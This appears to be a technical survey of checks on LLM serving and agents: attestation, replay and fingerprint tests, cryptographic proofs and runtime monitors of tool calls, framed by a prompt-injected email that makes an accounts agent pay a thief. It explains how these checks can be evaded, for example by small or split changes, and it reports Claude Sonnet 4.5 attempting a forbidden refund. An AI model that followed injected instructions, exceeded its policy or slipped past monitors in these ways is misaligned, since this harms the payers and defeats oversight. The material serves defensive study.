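Small devices often lack the protected memory to check a whole model, so *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a random sample of layers. The method is meant to let a device maker stop resellers from replacing the built-in language model with an unauthorised one.

Before the device ships, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a watermark, a secret pattern of bits that the maker can recover from the layer's output when it receives certain secret inputs. While the model runs, a protected area of the device periodically picks a few layers at random, copies them, feeds them the secret inputs and compares the recovered patterns with the expected ones. A single wrong bit stops the model. By default, the check runs every 100 tokens and, for Llama 3 8B, covers four of the model's 32 layers each time.

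On a device with an eight-core Arm processor, the checks increased the time per token by 8% to 9% on average and energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the protected area increased the time by 473% to 626%. The watermarks had almost no effect on the quality of the models' answers.

How well does sampling work? Suppose somebody alters one of the 32 layers, and each round checks four different layers, chosen independently of earlier rounds. A round misses the altered layer with probability 28/32, or 0.875. The probability that the change escapes ten rounds is

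0.875^10 ≈ 0.26

Ten rounds cover 1,000 tokens, so the change has about a one-in-four chance of going undetected through a fairly long conversation. Detection takes eight rounds on average, and getting the chance of missing the change below 1% takes 35 rounds, or 3,500 tokens. A request to make a payment may need fewer than 100 tokens, so an altered accounts agent could send the money before the first check.

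Zhang and colleagues give a more general formula. If a model has M layers, an attacker alters t of them, and each of r rounds checks k layers, then

P(escape) = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one altered layer, the fraction in brackets simplifies to (M − k)/M, which gives the same 0.875 as before. Yet they report a probability of escape of only 0.35% for ten rounds with this model. The difference comes entirely from their assumption that the attacker alters four layers. With two altered layers the formula gives 6.6%. Four is a reasonable assumption for a reseller who wants to run a substantially different model, but a single flipped bit affects only one layer.

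The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the device checks it. In the experiment, the researchers retrained four layers on other data, and all four failed. They did not test single flipped bits, which might leave the watermark readable. If the check caught an altered layer only half the time, a change to one layer would go undetected in one round with probability 1 − 0.5 × 4/32, or about 0.94, and in ten rounds with probability 0.52. Detection may be even less likely than this, because a change that has no effect on the watermark would go undetected in every round. Hashing the sampled layers would remove this weakness, since any flipped bit changes the hash.

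AttestLLM also relies on the device's operating system to report truthfully whether any software has modified the memory pages that hold the model. That may be acceptable for a phone, but it would not protect the accounts department against a dishonest provider, who controls the operating system. The watermarks also cover only the weights, so they would not reveal a damaged KV cache.

### Following the program's path

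A system can also go wrong by executing approved code in the wrong order. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should continue afterwards. If a flaw allows input data to overwrite this address, an attacker can redirect the program to another part of its own code without changing the code's hash. The 2009 system by Kil and colleagues looked for signs that stored addresses had been corrupted in this way. Control-flow attestation instead records the path the program takes and sends the record to a verifier, which compares it with a map of the permitted steps.

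*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends this method from ordinary processors to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce too much data to manage. But it runs them in groups of 32, and the active threads in a group execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore has one thread record the path for its group, and makes separate records when the group splits at a branch.

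It also records each time the processor starts a program on the GPU, including which program, from where in its own code, and with how many threads. Without these records, an attacker could swap one approved GPU program for another, and each program's path would still look normal. In the researchers' example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a legitimate model for a different task, which then mostly reports that the way is clear.

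They tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced a known attack that redirects a GPU program. The verifier raised an alarm when execution entered a function by a route that the map did not permit, and it raised no alarm during a normal run. They argue that the records of program starts would expose a swapped program, but they did not test this.

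WarpGuard reduced the throughput of eight image-processing models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only the start of each function, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block of instructions. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate. This may be fair for a robot with spare computing power, but few providers of large language models would accept even a halving of throughput, especially when protected GPUs can serve a model with a loss of 1% to 3%. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions. Hardware tracing keeps the overhead below 5% on ordinary processors, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

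The prototype collects the processor's path but does not verify it, and a person has to inspect the records of program starts by hand. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash function not designed to stop somebody from deliberately constructing a second program with the same hash. An attacker who has taken over a GPU program might also erase the records before the processor collects them, because the program can write to the memory where they are stored.

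The design does not cover attacks that inject new code into GPU memory, attacks that change only data on the GPU, or programs compiled at runtime, which some AI software uses. A model with altered weights or a damaged KV cache normally performs its multiplications with the same instructions as an intact one, so the recorded path would look normal. Protecting a running model would therefore require checks on the weights and the cache as well as control-flow attestation.

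### The fraudulent payment with perfect checks

Even if these checks caught every change, they would not have flagged the fraudulent payment, because the thief altered nothing on the machine. The cache check would not have flagged it either. The serving program stores the results for the email's tokens, including the thief's instruction, in the KV cache with those for everything else the model has read, and a checksum would only confirm that nobody had altered them since.

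## Did this output come from the claimed model?

The accounts department may suspect that its provider sometimes answers with a cheaper model from another machine. Honest providers often fail the obvious check, which is to run the same prompt through the claimed model and compare the two answers. They fail because the same model can give a different answer each time.

### Why re-running a prompt rarely reproduces the answer

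Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the serving program picks the next token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest logit, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers.

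The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers to produce a single logit. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the number of requests the server processes together in one batch, which the customer can neither see nor control. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks a token uses.

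These differences are tiny and usually matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy decoding in batches of different sizes with a reproducible reference run, using five open models and three sets of maths and programming problems. The chosen token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For four of the five models, the alternative was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. The KV cache did not drift gradually before the first change, but a single change can alter the rest of the answer. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, about 78% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change.

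Engineers can remove this variation with batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that give the same result whatever the batch size. A verifier can then re-run the prompt once and require an exact match, provided it uses the same model, software and type of GPU as the provider. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with H100 GPUs, in which the hashes of prompt, logits and tokens all matched. The type of GPU matters because the logits on A100 GPUs, an older type, differed from those on the H100 by about 10^-7.

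Making outputs reproducible also slows the service down. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens in the ordinary way, recomputing them in a fixed arrangement, and replacing any that differ before the user sees them. Chu and colleagues recompute only the near ties. For two models, near ties made up 15% to 19% of steps, and the method roughly halved the delay that LLM-42 adds. For a third model, they made up almost 50% of steps. Many providers also mix GPU types and write their own kernels, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical methods that tolerate small numerical differences.

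### Replaying the answer with a shared seed

Their main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token in the provider's answer is from the token the claimed model should have produced. A serving program generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so a provider and a verifier that use the same seed draw the same random numbers. Only rounding can then make an honest provider's tokens differ from the verifier's. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

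Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose tokens by Gumbel-Max sampling. For every token i in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the token's logit ℓ_i:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

It then outputs the token with the highest total. The Gumbel distribution ensures that this rule selects each token with the probability the model assigned to it.

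The verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and the answer together and computes these totals at every position. The provider's own earlier tokens serve as the context, so one discrepancy does not throw off the comparison at later positions. Processing a finished text is also often three to five times faster than generating it. If the verifier would have chosen token v and the provider reported token c, the score is

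score = z_v − z_c

up to a fixed maximum, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are only two candidate tokens. Token A has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, for a total of 5.2. Token B has a logit of 4.6 and noise of 0.9, for a total of 5.5, so the verifier picks B. A provider that also reports B scores 0, and one that reports A scores 0.3. An honest provider could have picked A only if rounding had shifted the gap between the two logits by at least 0.3.

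How suspicious a token score of 0.3 is depends on the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues ran the verifier on an H200 GPU and tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When an honest provider used the same setup, fewer than one token in 1,000 scored 0.3 or higher. When the honest provider used an A100, more than one in 100 did.

A single score is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens. To set the threshold, the verifier first collects batches of answers from the approved configuration on trusted hardware and measures how much their average scores vary. If only 1% of these batches exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1% per batch.

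The researchers tested the method on three open models with 2,000 chat prompts, changing one setting at a time. One of the changes was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and makes the model cheaper to run but usually somewhat worse. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a batch from the wrong configuration scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several GPU setups pooled together, they obtained:

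| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens. This makes detection look slightly easier than it is, because the AUC includes thresholds that would raise far too many false alarms. When the researchers considered only false-alarm rates below 1%, the corresponding figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

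The method failed to detect the temperature change at that false-alarm rate, even with 10,000 tokens. Honest runs on A100s had scored higher than runs at the wrong temperature, so a threshold high enough to accept the honest runs also accepted the wrong temperature. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Mixing GPU types made almost no difference for the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

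Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. For the larger Qwen model, an alternative serving program from Hugging Face deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit KV cache did, although it was supposed to perform the same computation. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their honest group. Including it would have made it harder to detect providers that had switched to an 8-bit cache.

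### From a suspicious batch to a suspicious answer

Token-DiFR can assess a provider's service over many answers, but it gives much weaker evidence about any single one. With 100 tokens, which may be more than a payment request contains, its AUC for detecting 4-bit quantization was only 0.79 at false-alarm rates below 1%. A mismatch in the account number might stand out, but if a cheaper model happened to produce the same tokens as the claimed one, the answer would contain no evidence of the switch.

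Occasional cheating is also harder to find. If the provider used the 4-bit model for 5% of requests, the average score would rise by only a twentieth as much. The number of tokens needed grows roughly with the square of that reduction, so 300 tokens would become about 120,000. That is still affordable, since Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. The department could check a random sample of last month's answers to learn whether the provider had been cheating on a meaningful scale.

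Doing this requires the weights, the complete prompt, the seed and the provider's sampling code. A customer of a closed model has few of these. Even with an open model, many providers do not let customers set the seed. No seed is needed at temperature 0, but a dishonest provider could run the claimed model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The researchers have also not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

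A November 2025 audit used temperature 0 to test five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores fell between those of the full-precision model and one with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's scores were close to those of an 8-bit model, which matched its advertised configuration. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. The answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra showed that both used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of their deviation, so neither service was necessarily running a worse model.

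### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods differ mainly in how much the verifier must have and how much a successful check establishes:

| Method | What the verifier needs | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | Weights, full prompt, seed, sampling code | The tokens in a batch fit the claimed model and sampling rule |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights, full prompt, extra data from the provider | The provider has results consistent with running the claimed model on this text |
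| Cryptographic proof | A public commitment to the weights, the proof | An exactly specified version of the model performed the computation covered by the proof |
| Black-box statistical test | Many answers from the service and from a trusted reference | The two sets of answers are statistically similar |

A TEE can also sign outputs, in which case the customer relies on the hardware and its keys instead.

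Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its logits. Comparing activations can expose a substituted model that comparing tokens would miss, because a cheaper model can choose the same token with different activations. TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. The verifier then runs the claimed model on the same text and compares its activations with the recorded ones.

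Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. If a is the list of activations for one token, typically more than 4,000 numbers, the provider multiplies it by a random matrix P with far fewer rows, perhaps eight, and sends the short list f = Pa. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections approximately preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart as well.

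This method needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took up to 20 tokens with the larger Qwen model. When an A100 served that model and an H200 verified it, the method needed 7.25 bytes of fingerprint per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. On matching hardware, both methods needed less than one byte per token. A verifier could therefore check even short individual answers, but the provider has to modify its serving program to record the fingerprints.

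Fingerprints do not show where the text came from. A dishonest provider could write "pay £4,000 to this account" itself, run the claimed model over the sentence and record the resulting activations. These would match the verifier's, because both parties ran the right model on the same words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, therefore call such fingerprints proofs of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". In experiments with Activation-DiFR, for example, detection was no better than guessing at false-alarm rates below 1% when the provider used the wrong random seed.

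Karvonen and colleagues argue that this matters little for cost-cutting, because a provider that wants valid fingerprints still has to run the expensive model. This is mostly right but somewhat overstated. A provider could let a small model write the answer and run the large one over the finished text only to produce the fingerprints, which is several times cheaper than generating the text with the large model.

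A bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 shows why sampling needs its own check. For weeks, its serving system had systematically excluded the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. If the fault affected only the choice of tokens, activation fingerprints would still have matched. Attestation would also have succeeded if the faulty software release had been approved. Token-DiFR would probably have raised an alarm, because the verifier would have kept giving the highest scores to tokens that the provider never chose. Anthropic has the weights needed to run such a check on its own traffic.

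Rarer faults are harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked at random between the top two candidates. For the larger Qwen model, the average score did not reveal the bug, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores revealed it when given 10,000 tokens.

### Cryptographic proofs

A customer of a closed model can't rerun it to check an answer because they don't have the weights, but a cryptographic proof can let them check the answer without the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. With the answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights, the prompt and the seed produce this output. The proof represents each step of the computation as equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them, so a false step has a negligible chance of passing.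 A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

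Proving has since become much faster. Anthropic's FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs for a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters. According to Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, it takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. One token takes this long because the proof has to cover the computation for the whole prompt.

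In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving that a 4,096-token sequence was run through Qwen2.5-32B. Generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and cost about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. For the accounts department, an extra 6.4 cents would be trivial on a £4,000 payment but would add substantially to the cost of sorting every email in the inbox.

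The two systems also check different parts of generation. By default, FlashProve checks one greedy token and does not check random sampling. It also accepts a reply that the provider cut short. Sable checks every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends it for auditors of open models.

Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, because a proof needs a computation with one right answer. The integer version is a slightly different model. With greedy decoding, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and it was somewhat worse at predicting text. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

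*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes this as a fundamental flaw, because a provider that serves the ordinary model cannot prove what it ran. That is a fair objection to adding integer proofs to an existing service, but a provider could serve the integer model instead. Solberg built a program that serves the integer model. It generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when handling a single request. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and was 2.7 times slower at reading long prompts.

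Song proposes to leave the floating-point service unchanged and prove only randomly selected pieces of the computation, within set rounding limits. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The check would catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the whole answer, but not one that changed a few digits of an account number. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from 50% to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has produced full proofs only for small models so far. One for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

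When the weights are public, the customer can check the output without a proof. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large matrices by lists of numbers. In Merbaum and colleagues' method, the server does these multiplications and sends the results to the customer's computer, which does the remaining, less demanding steps. To check that a result y equals the matrix M times the list x, the customer's computer tests whether a random combination of the entries of y has the value it should, using a specially encoded copy of M that anyone can prepare in advance. The encoding spreads any error over many entries, so a few random checks are likely to find it.

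An ordinary laptop generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 in this way, with almost no extra work for the server. The laptop needed a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. For an open model and a good connection, this looks more practical than a proof, but the customer has to take part in the computation and gets no compact proof to give an insurer later.

### Judging a service by its answers alone

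Black-box tests need neither the provider's cooperation nor any extra data. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar the texts are. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within one set do. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test draws one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the local model assigns to each. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the two models are the same.

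The accounts department could use the first test even with a closed model. It could save a few thousand answers on the day it approved the service and compare them with new ones every month. With a large enough sample, this would show whether the service had changed, but not whether it was using the advertised model when it was approved.

These tests are less sensitive than replaying the answers. Zhu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. A dishonest provider can also adjust its outputs to match the statistic being tested, such as the average improbability of the tokens according to the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until this average matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because its shared seed leaves the provider very few acceptable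 tokens.

Providers of the same model can differ enough for crude measurements to detect. In 2025, Moonshot AI compared vendors' versions of its open model Kimi K2 with a reference version. Some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference on coarse statistics about their tool calls. For a customer running an agent, this is more worrying than a change in writing style, because the agent acts through tool calls. But these figures don't show whether a vendor had quantized the weights, used the wrong conversation template or introduced a bug in the code that handles tool calls.

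Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that answers alone cannot settle such questions in general. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to token w, and Q(w) the probability that the service gives to it. Suppose Q never allows a token that P excludes. Then a provider can leave the weights alone and produce Q by adding

log(Q(w) / P(w))

to the logit of each token. A different model whose own probabilities are Q would give exactly the same distribution of answers.

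Suppose a customer asks which of two suppliers to use, and the original model names each half the time, but the service names the first supplier 70% of the time. The provider could have retrained the model, or it could have added 0.34 to the first supplier's logit and subtracted 0.51 from the second's. No number of further answers to this question would distinguish the two. Camargo notes that hidden system prompts and retrieved documents create the same ambiguity. An investigator needs other evidence, such as access to the logits, a replay with the approved model or an attestation of the serving software. Even then, a failed replay may have several possible explanations, such as the older conversation templates in the audit of Llama services.

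### A correct computation of a harmful answer

The fraudulent payment request would pass a replay, a fingerprint check and a cryptographic proof, because the approved model generated it from a prompt containing the thief's email. These checks would show only that the provider had not substituted a model or edited the account number.

False information from a tool would get through in the same way. If somebody had changed the account number in the supplier database, the model would correctly process the wrong number. Song explicitly says that his proofs don't cover whether tool outputs are true. The harmful behaviour may also come from the model itself. Rinberg and colleagues designed their method to catch compromised servers that smuggle out a model's weights in its answers, but they point out that it offers no defence if the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour, because those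 answers are what the model should produce. To stop the fraudulent payment, the department would have to check the payment request itself before it reached the bank.

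## Can tool calls be checked against rules before they take effect?

The accounts department's program read the model's request to pay the thief and made the transfer. It could have checked the request against a rule first.

### Traces, policies and verdicts

Computer scientists call this method runtime verification, and they used it on other kinds of software long before language models. It requires the trace of the run so far, a policy in a formal language, and a monitor that reads the trace one event at a time and gives a verdict after each one. For an agent, the events are mostly tool calls and their results. The verdict on the current run is exact, and anyone with the same trace and policy can reproduce it, but the method proves nothing about runs that haven't happened.

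The verdict can't always be a plain yes or no while a run is still going on. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) distinguish provisional verdicts, which later events could still change, from final ones, which mean that the trace violates or satisfies the policy whatever happens next.

An agent that reads an invoice and requests an unapproved payment violates the policy "never pay without approval". The violation is final because later approval would not undo it. A policy is called a safety property if every violation becomes final at some point in the trace. These are the policies that a monitor can enforce by blocking an action.

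No finite trace can confirm or refute the policy "every request is eventually answered". When a supplier asks a question, the provisional verdict becomes "not satisfied" until the supplier gets an answer. However long that takes, the policy isn't refuted, because the answer may still come. An answer doesn't confirm the policy either, since the next question might go unanswered. The department can make the policy checkable by adding a deadline, such as 24 hours. It can also treat the end of the agent's session as the end of the trace, as Xiao and colleagues do, and count any question still unanswered then as a violation.

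A monitor that can only block actions can't make the agent write a reply, but it can prevent the agent from stopping. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects the agent's finish signal while any duty remains open, up to a fixed number of calls.

ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, keeps only the part of each policy that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and updates it after every event. The monitor therefore doesn't have to reread the whole trace for each check, and the time this takes doesn't grow with the length of the run. In one of their tests, checking took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

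### Between the request and the bank

The same policy protects the department much better if it is checked before the payment rather than after. A monitor that reads yesterday's log can find the theft and help the bank trace the money, but the thief may have emptied the account by then. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that most commercial products for observing AI agents record a tool call only after the system has attempted it.

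AEGIS puts a gateway between a tool call and its execution. When the model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as malicious database commands, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call goes to a human reviewer, and the agent stays paused until the reviewer decides or five minutes have passed.

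AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when the model takes at least a second to respond.

The gateway's results on the 48 attacks are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Yuan and colleagues assembled the suite themselves from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that the patterns may miss unfamiliar variants. Even if the attacks were an independent random sample, zero failures in 48 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. A request to pay the thief would probably match none of the patterns, since the thief's account number looks like any other. The gateway would stop it only if the department had supplied a policy about payees.

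AEGIS also doesn't cover calls that bypass the instrumented software, such as a payment made by an old script with its own bank password. If the department later had to convince an insurer, it would need separate evidence that the gateway had been running.

### Four kinds of rule for the accounts agent

The simplest policy sets a limit on each call, such as the £5,000 limit that would let the £4,000 fraud through. The monitor checks each request on its own, so it would also miss a larger fraud split into several payments of £4,900.

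To enforce a rule about the order of calls, the monitor must remember earlier calls. A rule requiring approval before payment would block a fraudulent payment if nobody had approved anything. But if any earlier approval counts, approval of a £30 stationery bill would also let the fraudulent payment through.

The monitor can avoid this by comparing data from different events. It might require the payment to match the payee and amount in the approval, or the payee's account number to come from the supplier register. Anand and colleagues give an example from business travel, where the agent has to check the distance before booking. Their system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

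A time window limits how long an earlier event counts. An approval from last March perhaps should not authorise a payment today. The department could also allow at most three payments to one supplier in six hours, which would make it harder to split a large fraudulent payment into smaller ones.

Metric first-order temporal logic can express all four kinds of rule. One that combines order, data and time is

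ALWAYS ∀p ∀a ( pay(p, a) → ONCE[0, 24h] approved(p, a) )

In words, the rule is that at every point in the trace, for every payee p and every amount a, if the agent requests a payment of a to p, then somebody approved a payment of a to p within the previous 24 hours. The logic is "temporal" because it has operators such as ALWAYS and ONCE, where ONCE means "at least once up to now". It is "first-order" because the variables p and a range over all payees and amounts, and "metric" because ONCE can have a time window.

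In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran a similar rule in MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. Their rule allowed a data export only within 24 hours of consent. In an invented log with consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60. The three exports were identical, so a monitor that examined each call separately could not have distinguished them.

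### Checking a call while the model writes it

A gateway normally receives a finished request. Agent-C, a system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead checks the request while it is being generated. Developers write rules about which calls must come before or after others, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.

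Suppose T describes the calls so far, c the proposed call and R the rules. Agent-C asks the solver whether

T ∧ c ∧ R

can be true for some continuation of the run. If it can, the call goes ahead. If not, no later event could repair the violation, and Agent-C discards the call before any tool receives it.

After Agent-C rejects a call, its next step depends on its access to the model. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model began the call and have it choose again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with a closed model Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again, which uses more tokens. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it records an error that the model can read at the next step.

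In one test case, a customer of an online shop asks to return a camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify customers before doing anything else. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions comply with a written policy, looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C's rule permits the lookup only after a successful search for the customer's email address, and if the order exists and belongs to that customer.

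Another customer paid by credit card but asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund anyway. Agent-C queries the shop's records directly because the call history may not contain the original payment method. It blocked the refund, and the model passed the case to a human.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance is how well the agent kept to the policy, and utility is the share of tasks that it completed without breaking the policy:

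| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% compliance is not very surprising, because Agent-C never issues a call that the solver has rejected, and Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it does issue keeps the trace compliant. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The proof assumes that no other process changes the shop's records during the check. The gain in utility is more informative, because strict rules could easily have left the agent unable to finish its work. Part of that gain may come from how utility is defined, though, since a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure.

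### Estimating the probability of failure

Some questions about an agent don't have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is likely to finish within its budget. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes to estimate probabilities from the agent's own history. The developer defines a set of states, such as "invoice read" or "supplier found", and the system counts how often each action leads from one state to another. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times this led to state s′, the estimated probability is

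P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

These probabilities define a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain outcomes. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success or the lowest expected number of steps. Suppose the accounts agent's supplier lookups succeed 95% of the time, and 98% of payments go through after a successful lookup. The estimated probability of completing a payment is then 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. The system repeats the calculation as new data arrive and can raise an alarm when the result crosses a threshold.

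Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The estimates could show that the agent was stuck in a loop or unlikely to write a fix. However, the paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates are or how many failures they would catch. Developers also have to choose the states by hand, and a poor choice could hide the problem. For example, a payment to the thief counts as a success if "payment made" is a single state.

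This approach seems better suited to managing cost and reliability than to stopping fraud. The probability of a first attack can't be estimated from past frequencies because there are none, and a 93% chance of success is little help in deciding whether to release a particular payment waiting at the gateway.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work on attacks that the people who wrote the rules did not design. They fed recorded runs from public benchmarks to monitors without rerunning any agent. This makes the comparison reproducible, but it can't show how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

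The AgentDojo benchmark hides instructions in the material an agent reads while doing office tasks, and records whether each attack succeeds. It covers banking, travel, Slack messaging and a general workspace with email and calendars. Another benchmark, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a chain of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful last step.

The researchers wrote five generic rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

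- destroying something, such as deleting a file
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data outside
- changing a setting or operating a device

A program assigned each tool to a class by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name.

In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The program ignores the two read-only calls and passes the other two to the monitor as an approval followed by a destructive action. This order satisfies the rule, so the monitor raises no alarm. In another chain, the only event is an export, which the monitor flags because no approval came before it.

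The deletion example illustrates the logic well, but every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor should have raised an alarm. It counted the tool call as an approval because of the tool's name, although the agent had made the call itself. In the accounts department, an approval should count only if it comes from a person or system that the agent can't impersonate.

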